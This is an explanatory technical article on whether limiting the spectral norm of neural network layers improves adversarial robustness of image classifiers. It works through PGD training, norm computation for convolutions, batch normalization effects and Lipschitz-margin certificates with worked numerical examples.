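# Spectral normalization and adversarial robustness: does limiting a network's operator norm help adversarial training?

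## What are adversarial training and the spectral norm?

Adversarial training makes a neural network more resistant to small malicious changes to its input by training it on inputs that an attack has already altered, instead of the originals. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which multiplying by that matrix can lengthen a vector. A neural network is mostly a chain of matrix multiplications, so matrices with large spectral norms can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output, and the network may give a different answer. Engineers can try to prevent this by training the network on attacks, limiting the spectral norms of its matrices, or both. Researchers disagree about whether limiting the norms still helps once a network has trained on attacks.

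### Adversarial examples

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which receive an image as a list of numbers $x$. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $x$ has 3,072 entries. The network returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The logits are written $f(x)$, and the class with the highest logit is the network's prediction. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so the prediction is correct exactly when the margin is positive.

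In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. They succeeded for every network and image they tried, and called the altered images "adversarial examples". On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice. Random noise is far less harmful. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still about 50% under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while a much fainter adversarial change reduced it to zero.

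*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple calculation to show how tiny changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who changes every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each one changes by only ε, and images have thousands of inputs. Random noise has much less effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel.

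The definition of an adversarial example must limit the attacker, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the whole picture. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the change $\delta$ that the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry. An adversarial example is then an input with valid pixel values that lies within distance ε of a correctly classified input but that the network assigns to a different class.

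Robustness figures for different norms cannot be compared directly, because each norm allows different changes to an image. A common ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 steps on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes all 3,072 entries by this amount makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 1.74 could make that same change, but could instead change a few pixels by much more than 0.031.

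Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter each image within the budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can also leave an image unchanged.

### Training against an attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

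$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct class of $x$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data.

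Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which was still the most widely used one in 2024 according to *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024). (Strictly it is an ascent, since the attacker wants more loss, and some authors name it accordingly.) It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step. For an ℓ∞ budget the step is

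$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the attack can change a colour value of 120 in the original photograph to anything between 112 and 128. A backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises for each input value. If earlier steps have brought the value to 127 and its gradient is positive, the next step raises it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient is negative, the step lowers the value to 125 and the projection leaves it there. Each step changes all 3,072 values at once in this way. With an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled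 to a fixed length, and if the total change is longer than ε, the projection shortens it to ε.

After seven such steps, the trainer gives the network the altered image in place of the original, with the same label, and updates the weights as usual. The method takes a lot of compute because each attack step requires another forward and backward pass. It is also approximate, since PGD finds a local maximum of the loss and a higher one may exist elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better.

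Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The same kind of network had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training. Adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy, and robust accuracy is typically far lower still.

Four relatives of PGD training come up constantly in this literature:

- The fast gradient method takes a single step of full size ε along the gradient. In its ℓ∞ form, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, it adds ε times the sign of the gradient.
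- TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, minimizes the loss on the clean image plus a weighted penalty on the largest difference that an attack can make between the clean and the attacked output.
- Adversarial logit pairing, from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, adds to adversarial training a penalty on the ℓ2 distance between the logits of an image and those of its attacked copy.
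- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is a test and not a training method: it runs four different attacks, two of them versions of PGD that choose their own step size.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight in TRADES from 0.1 to 5 on a CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

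Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples and makes a network look more robust than it is. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, by more than 10% for 13 of them. One cause they identified is that very large logits make the gradient of the usual loss round to zero, which leaves PGD without a gradient to use. Dividing the logits by a constant lets the attack work again without changing the network's predictions. Robust accuracy measured with PGD in an older paper is therefore best read as an upper estimate.

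### How far a matrix stretches a vector

Close to one input, a network behaves like a matrix. The matrix in question is the Jacobian $J$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which logit $i$ changes as input number $j$ changes. For a small change $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta .$$

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For these networks the formula is exact as long as $\delta$ does not switch any unit on or off. How much damage a small change can do then depends on how far $J$ can stretch a vector.

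A network with two inputs and two logits is enough to see how this works. Let its Jacobian at some point be

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Changing only the first input by one, $(1,0)$, changes the output by $(3,4)$, which has length 5. Changing only the second input by one changes the output by $(0,5)$, also of length 5. This matrix can produce a longer output change when both inputs change. The diagonal change $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ also has length one, but it produces $(3,9)/\sqrt2$, of length $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$. The opposite diagonal $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ produces $(3,-1)/\sqrt2$, of length $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$.

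These two lengths are the singular values of $J$. Geometrically, the matrix turns the circle of all vectors of length one into an ellipse, and the singular values are the ellipse's longest and shortest radius. To compute them, multiply the transpose of $J$ by $J$ and take the square roots of the eigenvalues:

$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{with eigenvalues } 45 \text{ and } 5 .$$

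The eigenvectors, here the two diagonals, are the input directions that the matrix stretches most and least. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so $\|J\|_2 = \sqrt{45}$. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can move this network's logits by at most 0.67, and reaches that maximum by increasing or decreasing both inputs by the same amount.

An attacker with a budget in another norm needs another measure. The (p,q)-operator norm, in the form that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, use, is

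$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|Jv\|_q ,$$

the largest ℓq length of the output over inputs of ℓp length one. The spectral norm is the case p = q = 2. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker may change both inputs by the full amount, so $(1,1)$ itself is available. It produces $(3,9)$, and the (∞,2)-norm of the example is $\sqrt{90} \approx 9.49$. A limit on the spectral norm restrains an ℓ∞ attacker only indirectly, and the gap between the two norms can widen as the number of inputs grows.

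Programs usually find the spectral norm of a large matrix by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the transpose, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each round enlarges the vector's component along the most stretched direction more than any other, so after enough rounds the vector lies almost entirely along that direction. The factor by which the matrix lengthens this final vector is the spectral norm. When the matrix is a network's Jacobian, each round takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, much like a PGD step, and Roth and colleagues proved a theorem based on this similarity.

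### From layers to a whole network

The Jacobian describes the network at one input and changes from input to input. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, and a local Lipschitz constant is the same maximum over only the pairs near a given input. For a ReLU network, the local constant equals the spectral norm of the Jacobian if no unit switches on or off in that neighbourhood.

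A network's local and global Lipschitz constants can differ greatly. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal robust classifier whose output is nearly constant within each class's region and changes sharply in the empty space between classes. Its local constant is close to zero at every real image, but its global constant is very large because of the sharp changes between classes.

Computing the global constant exactly is impractical for large networks, but the layers give an upper bound on it. Write a layer as $\phi(Wa + b)$, where $a$ is its input, $W$ its weight matrix, $b$ a fixed offset and $\phi$ the activation. Assume that $\phi$ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never pushes two values further apart. ReLU qualifies, since cutting off negative numbers can only bring values closer together. For two inputs $a$ and $a'$ to the layer,

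$$\|\phi(Wa+b)-\phi(Wa'+b)\|_2 \;\le\; \|Wa - Wa'\|_2 \;\le\; \|W\|_2\,\|a-a'\|_2 .$$

The first inequality holds because of the assumption on $\phi$, with the offset cancelling, and the second is the definition of the spectral norm. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the factors multiply. For a network with $K$ layers,

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \;\le\; \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|W_k\|_2\Big)\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

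This bound is easy to compute and holds for every input, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 3 and its second by 1/3, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has spectral norm 3, so the bound is 9, but the two together leave every vector's length unchanged. The product is tight only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that the bound can also grow exponentially with depth. For example, ten layers of norm 2 give a bound of 1,024.

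### Where the question comes from

Both remedies go back to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who derived the product bound above and proposed the layers' norms as a conservative measure of how unstable a network is. For AlexNet's eight layers with weights, they computed bounds between 2.75 and 11, which multiply to roughly 790,000. They noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove they exist, since it may be loose. They suggested penalizing the bounds during training but reported no experiment with the penalty. They did try adversarial training, mixing a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit classifier. Its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) alone.

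Adversarial training then developed faster. The fast gradient method reduced the computation it required, and PGD made it hold up against stronger attacks. The expectation that networks with smaller Lipschitz constants should be more robust persisted, and *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) still repeats it.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) combined adversarial training with spectral normalization in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*. Adversarially trained networks do much worse on attacked test images than on attacked training images, and Farnia and colleagues argued that capping each layer's spectral norm would narrow that gap. They reported better test accuracy under attack in almost all of their experiments. However, the cap may not matter much, because Roth and colleagues found that adversarial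 training already shrinks the singular values of the Jacobian around the data, where attacks take place. A cap on the layers applies everywhere, including regions that contain no images, and may take away flexibility that the network needs to fit the attacked examples at all.

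## How is a layer's spectral norm limited in practice?

Training changes a network's weights thousands of times, so limiting the spectral norm requires a procedure that takes little compute and runs at every update. One option is to add a penalty to the loss, which discourages large norms but sets no ceiling. The other is to rescale the weights so that the norm cannot exceed a chosen value. Both are simple for an ordinary matrix but harder for convolutional layers, and the limit doesn't cover some common parts of a network.

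### Penalties and caps

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, used a penalty. They wanted better accuracy on unseen images, not resistance to an attacker, and suspected that networks do worse on new data when they are too sensitive to small changes. Their training problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(\theta,x_i,y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma(W_k)^2 ,$$

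where $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm of $W$ and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Training with this penalty requires its gradient. Let $v$ be the input direction that $W$ stretches most and $u$ the direction of the resulting output, both of length one, so that $Wv = \sigma u$. A small change $dW$ in the weights changes σ by $u^\top dW\, v$, provided the largest singular value is strictly larger than the second. The gradient of $\sigma^2/2$ is therefore $\sigma u v^\top$. At learning rate η, the penalty subtracts $\eta\lambda\sigma uv^\top$ from $W$ in each training step, which multiplies the largest singular value by $1-\eta\lambda$ and leaves the others unchanged. Weight decay instead shrinks every singular value, because it penalizes the sum of their squares. Yoshida and Miyato were concerned about weight decay because a matrix that shrinks its input in all directions may lose useful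 information.

Computing σ, $u$ and $v$ exactly at every update would take too long, so Yoshida and Miyato run one round of power iteration per update, starting from the $v$ of the previous update. One update barely changes $W$, so the old vector is already close to the right direction. The penalty also depends only on the weights, so one estimate serves the whole batch of images. Roth and colleagues instead penalize the Jacobian, which requires separate rounds of power iteration for each training image.

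Power iteration approaches the spectral norm σ from below, because a matrix can't stretch a unit vector by more than σ. For the two-by-two Jacobian in the previous section, power iteration starting from $(1,0)$ gives 5, 6.672 and 6.7077 as its first three estimates, and the true value is 6.7082. A cap that relies on an estimate from too few iterations therefore lets the true norm slightly exceed the limit.

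Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced the penalty with a fixed norm. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Its training is often unstable, and Miyato and colleagues wanted to keep the discriminator's slope bounded. At each update, for each layer, their algorithm does the following:

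1. It runs one round of power iteration, $v \leftarrow W^\top u/\|W^\top u\|_2$ and then $u \leftarrow Wv/\|Wv\|_2$, from the stored vector $u$.
2. It estimates the norm as $\sigma \approx u^\top W v$ and sets $\bar W = W/\sigma$.
3. It computes the loss with $\bar W$ and updates the unscaled $W$ by the gradient, taking the division into account.

Every layer then has norm one, so by the product bound the whole discriminator's Lipschitz constant is at most one. The norms Miyato and colleagues tracked during training stayed mostly between 1 and 1.05, although two layers were off by more than 0.1 at the start.

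The division by σ changes the gradient. Let $h$ be the layer's input, δ the gradient of the training objective with respect to the layer's output, and $\hat{\mathbb E}$ the average over the batch. The gradient with respect to $W$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\hat{\mathbb E}[\delta h^\top] - \kappa\, u v^\top\Big), \qquad \kappa = \hat{\mathbb E}[\delta^\top \bar W h].$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second has the same form $uv^\top$ as in Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, but its strength κ comes from the current batch instead of being tuned. When κ is positive, this term keeps the layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction. The norm limit holds for every input, whatever the batch.

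Fixing the norm at exactly one also enlarges matrices whose norm is smaller. Farnia and colleagues use a looser rule,

$$W_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{W}{\max(1,\ \sigma(W)/\beta)} ,$$

which leaves $W$ alone if its norm is at most β and otherwise scales it down to β. They found that this trained classifiers faster. They chose β for each experiment by trying four to six values on 500 held-out images. The product bound for $K$ such layers is $\beta^K$.

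Both rules divide the whole matrix by one number, which shrinks the small singular values along with the large ones. Singular value clipping splits the matrix into its singular values and directions, replaces every singular value above β with β while leaving the others unchanged, and multiplies the pieces back together. The table shows what each method does to two small matrices, with β = 2 and penalties strong enough to shrink a value by 10% in one step.

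| Method | Singular values 4 and 1 become | Singular values 0.5 and 0.25 become |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, one step | 3.6 and 0.9 | 0.45 and 0.225 |
| Spectral norm penalty, one step | 3.6 and 1 | 0.45 and 0.25 |
| $W/\sigma(W)$ | 1 and 0.25 | 1 and 0.5 |
| $W/\max(1,\sigma(W)/\beta)$ | 2 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.25 |
| Clipping at β | 2 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.25 |

Clipping preserves the most of the original matrix, but it needs all the singular values, and power iteration finds only the largest. (Orthogonal layers go further and set every singular value to one.)

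### The true norm of a convolution

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This operation is linear, so it has a matrix and a spectral norm, but the matrix is far too big to write out. If the input and output each have 32 × 32 positions and 64 channels (a channel is one grid of values, like the red values of a photograph), the matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. With 3 × 3 filters, the layer stores only 36,864 weights, which together are called the kernel.

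As a shortcut, Yoshida and Miyato, and later Miyato and colleagues, rearranged the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and limited that matrix's norm. This smaller matrix describes how one patch of the image affects the output at one position. But the patches overlap, so with a 3 × 3 filter, changing one pixel affects up to nine positions.

For example, a filter with nine entries of 1/3 has norm 1 when rearranged into a row of nine numbers. But if every pixel of an image rises by 1, every output value away from the edges rises by 3. The convolution therefore stretches this change by a factor of about 3, even though the rearranged filter's norm is only 1.

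How large can the error get? Let $p_i$ be the patch at position $i$ and $\hat K$ the rearranged kernel of a $k \times k$ filter. Each pixel belongs to at most $k^2$ patches, so

$$\|\mathrm{conv}(x)\|_2^2 = \sum_i \|\hat K p_i\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|\hat K\|_2^2 \sum_i \|p_i\|_2^2 \;\le\; k^2\,\|\hat K\|_2^2\,\|x\|_2^2 .$$

The true norm can thus be up to $k$ times that of the rearranged kernel. The ratio depends on the weights, and is 1 for a filter with a single nonzero entry and about 3 for the filter above. Miyato and colleagues noted in a footnote that the two norms differ only by some fixed factor, but such a factor only bounds the ratio. Because the ratio varies, choosing a smaller target for the kernel's norm cannot correct the error exactly.

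Farnia and colleagues checked this on an AlexNet with two convolutional layers, trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 with β = 1.60. When they normalized the rearranged kernels to 1.60, the layers had norms of 7.72 and 7.45. These are close to the maximum for a 5 × 5 filter, which is five times the kernel's norm. Together, the two layers contributed a factor of 57.5 to the product bound instead of the intended 2.56. The network also went back to fitting its attacked training images almost perfectly, which the correct limit had prevented.

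Their own method runs power iteration on the convolution itself. Power iteration only requires multiplying by the matrix and by its transpose, so the matrix never has to be written out. Applying the convolution multiplies by the matrix, and applying the transposed convolution, which deep learning software already provides, multiplies by the transpose. The rest of the procedure is the same as for an ordinary matrix, except that the stored vector is an array in the shape of the layer's input. This works for any stride (how far the filter moves at each step) and any padding (the values that fill in beyond the edge of the image). One round per update is again enough.

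Spectral normalization adds little training time when the network trains on attacks. Farnia and colleagues timed 40 passes through the training data on one graphics card. For AlexNet with ℓ2 PGD training, normalization raised the time from 2,917 to 3,077 seconds, or about 5%. Without attacks, the time rose from 229 to 283 seconds, or 24%. For a ResNet, a deeper network, the increases were 10% with PGD and 73% without. The percentages are lower with PGD because its 15 attack steps take up most of the time. PGD training of an Inception network took 39% less time with normalization, but normalization only adds computation, so something else probably differed between those runs. The correct method took between 2% less and 11% more time than the kernel shortcut.

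### Exact spectra and faster bounds

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, found a way to compute all the singular values of a convolution. They assume that the filter moves one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edges, so a filter that extends past the right side of the image picks up pixels from the left. Such a convolution changes only the height and position of a wave pattern. The Fourier transform splits an $n \times n$ image into $n^2$ such waves. With one input and one output channel, the singular values are the absolute values of the filter's two-dimensional Fourier transform. For the filter with nine entries of 1/3, the largest singular value belongs to the constant pattern and equals the sum of the entries, which is 3.

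With $m$ input and $m$ output channels, each wave has an $m \times m$ matrix in place of a single factor. The layer's singular values are those of all $n^2$ small matrices. Computing them takes two lines of Python with the NumPy library. The running time grows as $n^2m^2(m+\log n)$, while a direct decomposition of the full matrix takes time of order $n^6m^3$. For 64 channels of 32 × 32 values, this makes the computation roughly a million times faster, ignoring constant factors. Most real layers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, so for them the result is an approximation.

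Once all the singular values are known, they can be clipped, but this changes the filter's Fourier transform, and the resulting filter usually covers the whole image instead of a 3 × 3 patch. Cutting it back to 3 × 3 changes the singular values again. Sedghi and colleagues alternate between the two corrections and clip only periodically during training. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that some spectra are impossible for a convolution. A 1 × 1 filter with one channel multiplies every pixel by the same number, so all its singular values are equal and no method can lower only some of them.

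*Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024) gives simple upper and lower bounds on the spectral norm of convolutional layers with wrap-around padding and only one input or one output channel. If all the filter's entries are positive, the bounds are equal, so they give the exact norm.

*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) derives formulas for two other operator norms instead of using the spectral norm. The (∞,∞)-norm of a convolution is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that feed one output channel, maximized over the channels. The (1,1)-norm is a similar sum over the weights that can multiply one input value, with a correction for the stride. Both take almost no time to compute. The following times, in seconds, are for 100 computations with 3 × 3 filters.

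| Channels in and out | Power iteration | Fourier method | (1,1)-norm | (∞,∞)-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 32 | 26.5 | 5.75 | 0.00605 | 0.00576 |
| 128 and 256 | 29.0 | 98.0 | 0.00576 | 0.00560 |
| 256 and 512 | 59.4 | 490 | 0.0117 | 0.00898 |

The Fourier method is faster for small layers, and power iteration is faster for large ones. Farnia and colleagues' training needs only one round of power iteration per update, so these figures do not measure how much normalization slows training.

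Liang and Huang argue that their norms can stand in for the spectral norm, because each one bounds it up to a constant. But that constant can be large, since the spectral norm of a matrix with $r$ rows can be up to $\sqrt r$ times its (∞,∞)-norm, or 256 times for 65,536 outputs. Combining the two norms gives a much better bound, since $\|W\|_2^2 \le \|W\|_{1,1}\,\|W\|_{\infty,\infty}$ for any matrix. For the filter with nine entries of 1/3, both norms are 3 and the bound is exact.

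They also turned the formulas into a penalty called norm decay, which adds the average of the layers' (1,1)- or (∞,∞)-norms to the loss. The gradient takes little compute because each kernel entry contributes +1, −1 or 0. The entries that determine the maximum can change abruptly from one update to the next, so norm decay smooths the gradients with a running average.

Gram iteration is another fast method for the spectral norm, and its estimates are always upper bounds. It replaces $W$ with $W^\top W$, which squares every singular value, and repeats. After $t$ rounds the largest value dominates the rest, and

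$$\|W\|_2 \le \|W^{(t)}\|_F^{\,1/2^t},$$

where $W^{(t)}$ is the matrix after $t$ rounds and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the two-by-two Jacobian from before, zero, one and two rounds give 7.071, 6.729 and 6.7083, against the true 6.7082. Power iteration came from the other side. A proof that a network is robust needs an upper bound, since an estimate that is even slightly too low could certify an input that an attacker can still change.

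### Parts of a network outside the limit

Batch normalization can undo a cap completely. Many image classifiers place it directly after a convolution. For each channel, it subtracts the mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned offset $b$. If spectral normalization has divided the weights by σ, both the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor:

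$$\mathrm{BN}\!\left(\frac{Wx}{\sigma}\right) = \gamma\,\frac{Wx/\sigma - \mathrm{mean}(Wx)/\sigma}{\mathrm{std}(Wx)/\sigma} + b$$

$$= \gamma\,\frac{Wx - \mathrm{mean}(Wx)}{\mathrm{std}(Wx)} + b = \mathrm{BN}(Wx).$$

Scaling down a convolution followed by batch normalization reduces the convolution's norm but leaves the network's function almost unchanged. The function changes slightly because implementations add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. After training, batch normalization uses stored averages instead of each batch's own statistics. The two layers then act as one matrix, in which each row of the convolution's matrix $W$ is multiplied by its channel's γ and divided by its stored standard deviation. To be effective, a limit has to apply to this combined matrix.

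Sedghi and colleagues nevertheless found that a norm limit and batch normalization "are not redundant". Clipping reduced the test error of a ResNet with batch normalization from 6.2% to 5.3% on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the derivation above, which covers only dividing all the weights by one number. Clipping also changes the relative sizes of the singular values, which batch normalization does not restore. Smaller weights also receive larger gradients when batch normalization follows, so even pure rescaling can affect training.

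In a network with batch normalization, a small norm for the convolution alone is weak evidence that the network is insensitive to its input. The norm decay penalty does not account for batch normalization either, since it counts only the convolutional and fully connected layers. Farnia and colleagues left batch normalization out of their main experiments, and Miyato and colleagues removed it from the residual blocks of their discriminator.

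Residual blocks pose a milder problem. Such a block adds its input to the output of a branch of layers, $x + g(x)$. If the branch has Lipschitz constant $\ell$, then

$$\|x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\|_2 \;\le\; \|x-x'\|_2+\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2 \;\le\; (1+\ell)\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

Even if every layer in the branch has norm at most one, a residual block can still double a change in its input, so the bound for eight blocks in a row is $2^8 = 256$. Averaging the skip path and the branch instead of adding them lowers the block's bound to $(1+\ell)/2$, where $\ell$ is the branch's Lipschitz bound.

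Dot-product attention, the central operation of transformer networks, has no finite global Lipschitz constant at all if its inputs are unbounded. It replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. The weights come from the items' dot products, which pass through an exponential and are then scaled to sum to one. Consider three items that are single numbers, $h$, $t$ and $-t$, and let every weight matrix be the identity, with norm one. The new value of the first item is

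$$\frac{h\,e^{h^2} + t\,e^{ht} - t\,e^{-ht}}{e^{h^2}+e^{ht}+e^{-ht}} .$$

At $h = 0$ the three weights are equal and the result is zero. Its slope with respect to $h$ there is $(1+2t^2)/3$, which is 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. No nonzero cap on the weight matrices can bound this slope for every $t$. If the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, the Lipschitz constant is finite but depends on the range of the inputs as well as the norms of the weight matrices.

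## What does a small Lipschitz constant guarantee?

An attack such as PGD can show that a network is vulnerable at some image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust there, because a better attack may succeed. A Lipschitz constant can guarantee robustness to small perturbations, because together with the margin at an image, it gives a distance within which no attack can change the prediction.

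### From slope to safe distance

Suppose the logits have Lipschitz constant $L$ in the ℓ2 norm, and the network classifies $x$ correctly with margin $m$. To make a wrong class $j$ win, the attacker has to bring the difference $f_y - f_j$ from at least $m$ down to zero. A perturbation δ can move the vector of logits by a distance of at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The attacker uses this distance best by lowering the correct logit and raising the wrong one by equal amounts. Each then moves by $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt2$, and the difference shrinks by $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$. So for every wrong class

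$$f_y(x+\delta) - f_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m - \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

and the prediction cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L} .$$

For example, let the correct logit be 3, the highest wrong logit 1, and $L = 4$. The nearest tie is where both logits equal 2. Each logit has to move by 1 to reach it, so the output has to move a distance of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. The output moves at most 4 units per unit of input, so the input has to change by at least $1.41/4 \approx 0.35$. A perturbation larger than this may or may not succeed.

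Multiplying the last layer's weights and offsets by ten changes the logits to 30 and 10, the margin to 20 and the Lipschitz constant to 40, but the safe distance is still 0.35. Dividing them by ten instead lowers the constant to 0.4 and also leaves the safe distance unchanged. A small Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't guarantee robustness by itself, because the safe distance depends on the ratio of margin to constant. If spectral normalization shrinks the margins by the same factor as the constant, the network is no more robust than before. It helps only if training under it produces weights with a higher ratio.

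An ℓ2 guarantee also protects against ℓ∞ attacks, but only much weaker ones. The common ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 allows changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.74, so a safe ℓ2 distance of 0.35 covers only about a fifth of that budget.

### Training for the ratio

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved this certificate and built a training method on it. For a chosen safe distance $c$, the certificate holds if the correct logit exceeds every wrong one by at least $\sqrt2\,cL$, so the method adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to all the wrong logits before computing the loss. In the example above, with $c = 0.5$, it adds 2.83. The logits 3 and 1 become 3 and 3.83, so a correctly classified image gets the loss of a misclassified one. Scaling the logits up by ten doesn't fix this, because $L$ also grows tenfold and the adjusted logits become 30 and 38.3. The network has to widen its margin relative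 to $L$.

At each update, the method recomputes $L$ from the norms of the layers, using one round of power iteration. This takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. The method counts batch normalization as part of the network's linear operations, so batch normalization cannot bypass the limit. If $c$ is very large, the best solution is a network that gives the same output for every image.

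On a small convolutional network, the method raised the median certified distance from 0.012 to 1.02, which exceeds the median length (0.97) of the attacks that Tsuzuku and colleagues found against the ordinary network. They also trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and attacked it with a gradient-based ℓ2 attack. The table gives accuracy in percent at several perturbation sizes.

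| Perturbation size | Lipschitz-margin training | Spectral norm penalty | Parseval network | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.38 | 98.27 | 98.30 | 98.31 |
| 0.2 | 86.90 | 73.66 | 71.35 | 72.38 |
| 0.5 | 55.11 | 20.35 | 17.92 | 20.98 |
| 1.0 | 17.69 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 2.02 |

The spectral norm penalty of Yoshida and Miyato did about as well as weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues give two reasons why their own method did better. It enlarges the margins, and batch normalization in the other networks cancels the limit on the weights. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It used one attack without random restarts, so the accuracies are upper estimates, and it did not include adversarial training.

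### How loose the product bound can be

The certificate needs an upper bound on $L$, and the usual one is the product of the layers' spectral norms. Every factor by which this product exceeds the true constant shortens the certified distance by the same factor. The earlier pair of layers that undo each other had a product of 9 and a true norm of 1. With larger entries the excess grows:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

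Here the product bound is 100, but the true constant is still 1, with or without a ReLU between the layers. At a margin of 2, the product bound certifies a distance of 0.014, while the true constant would certify 1.41.

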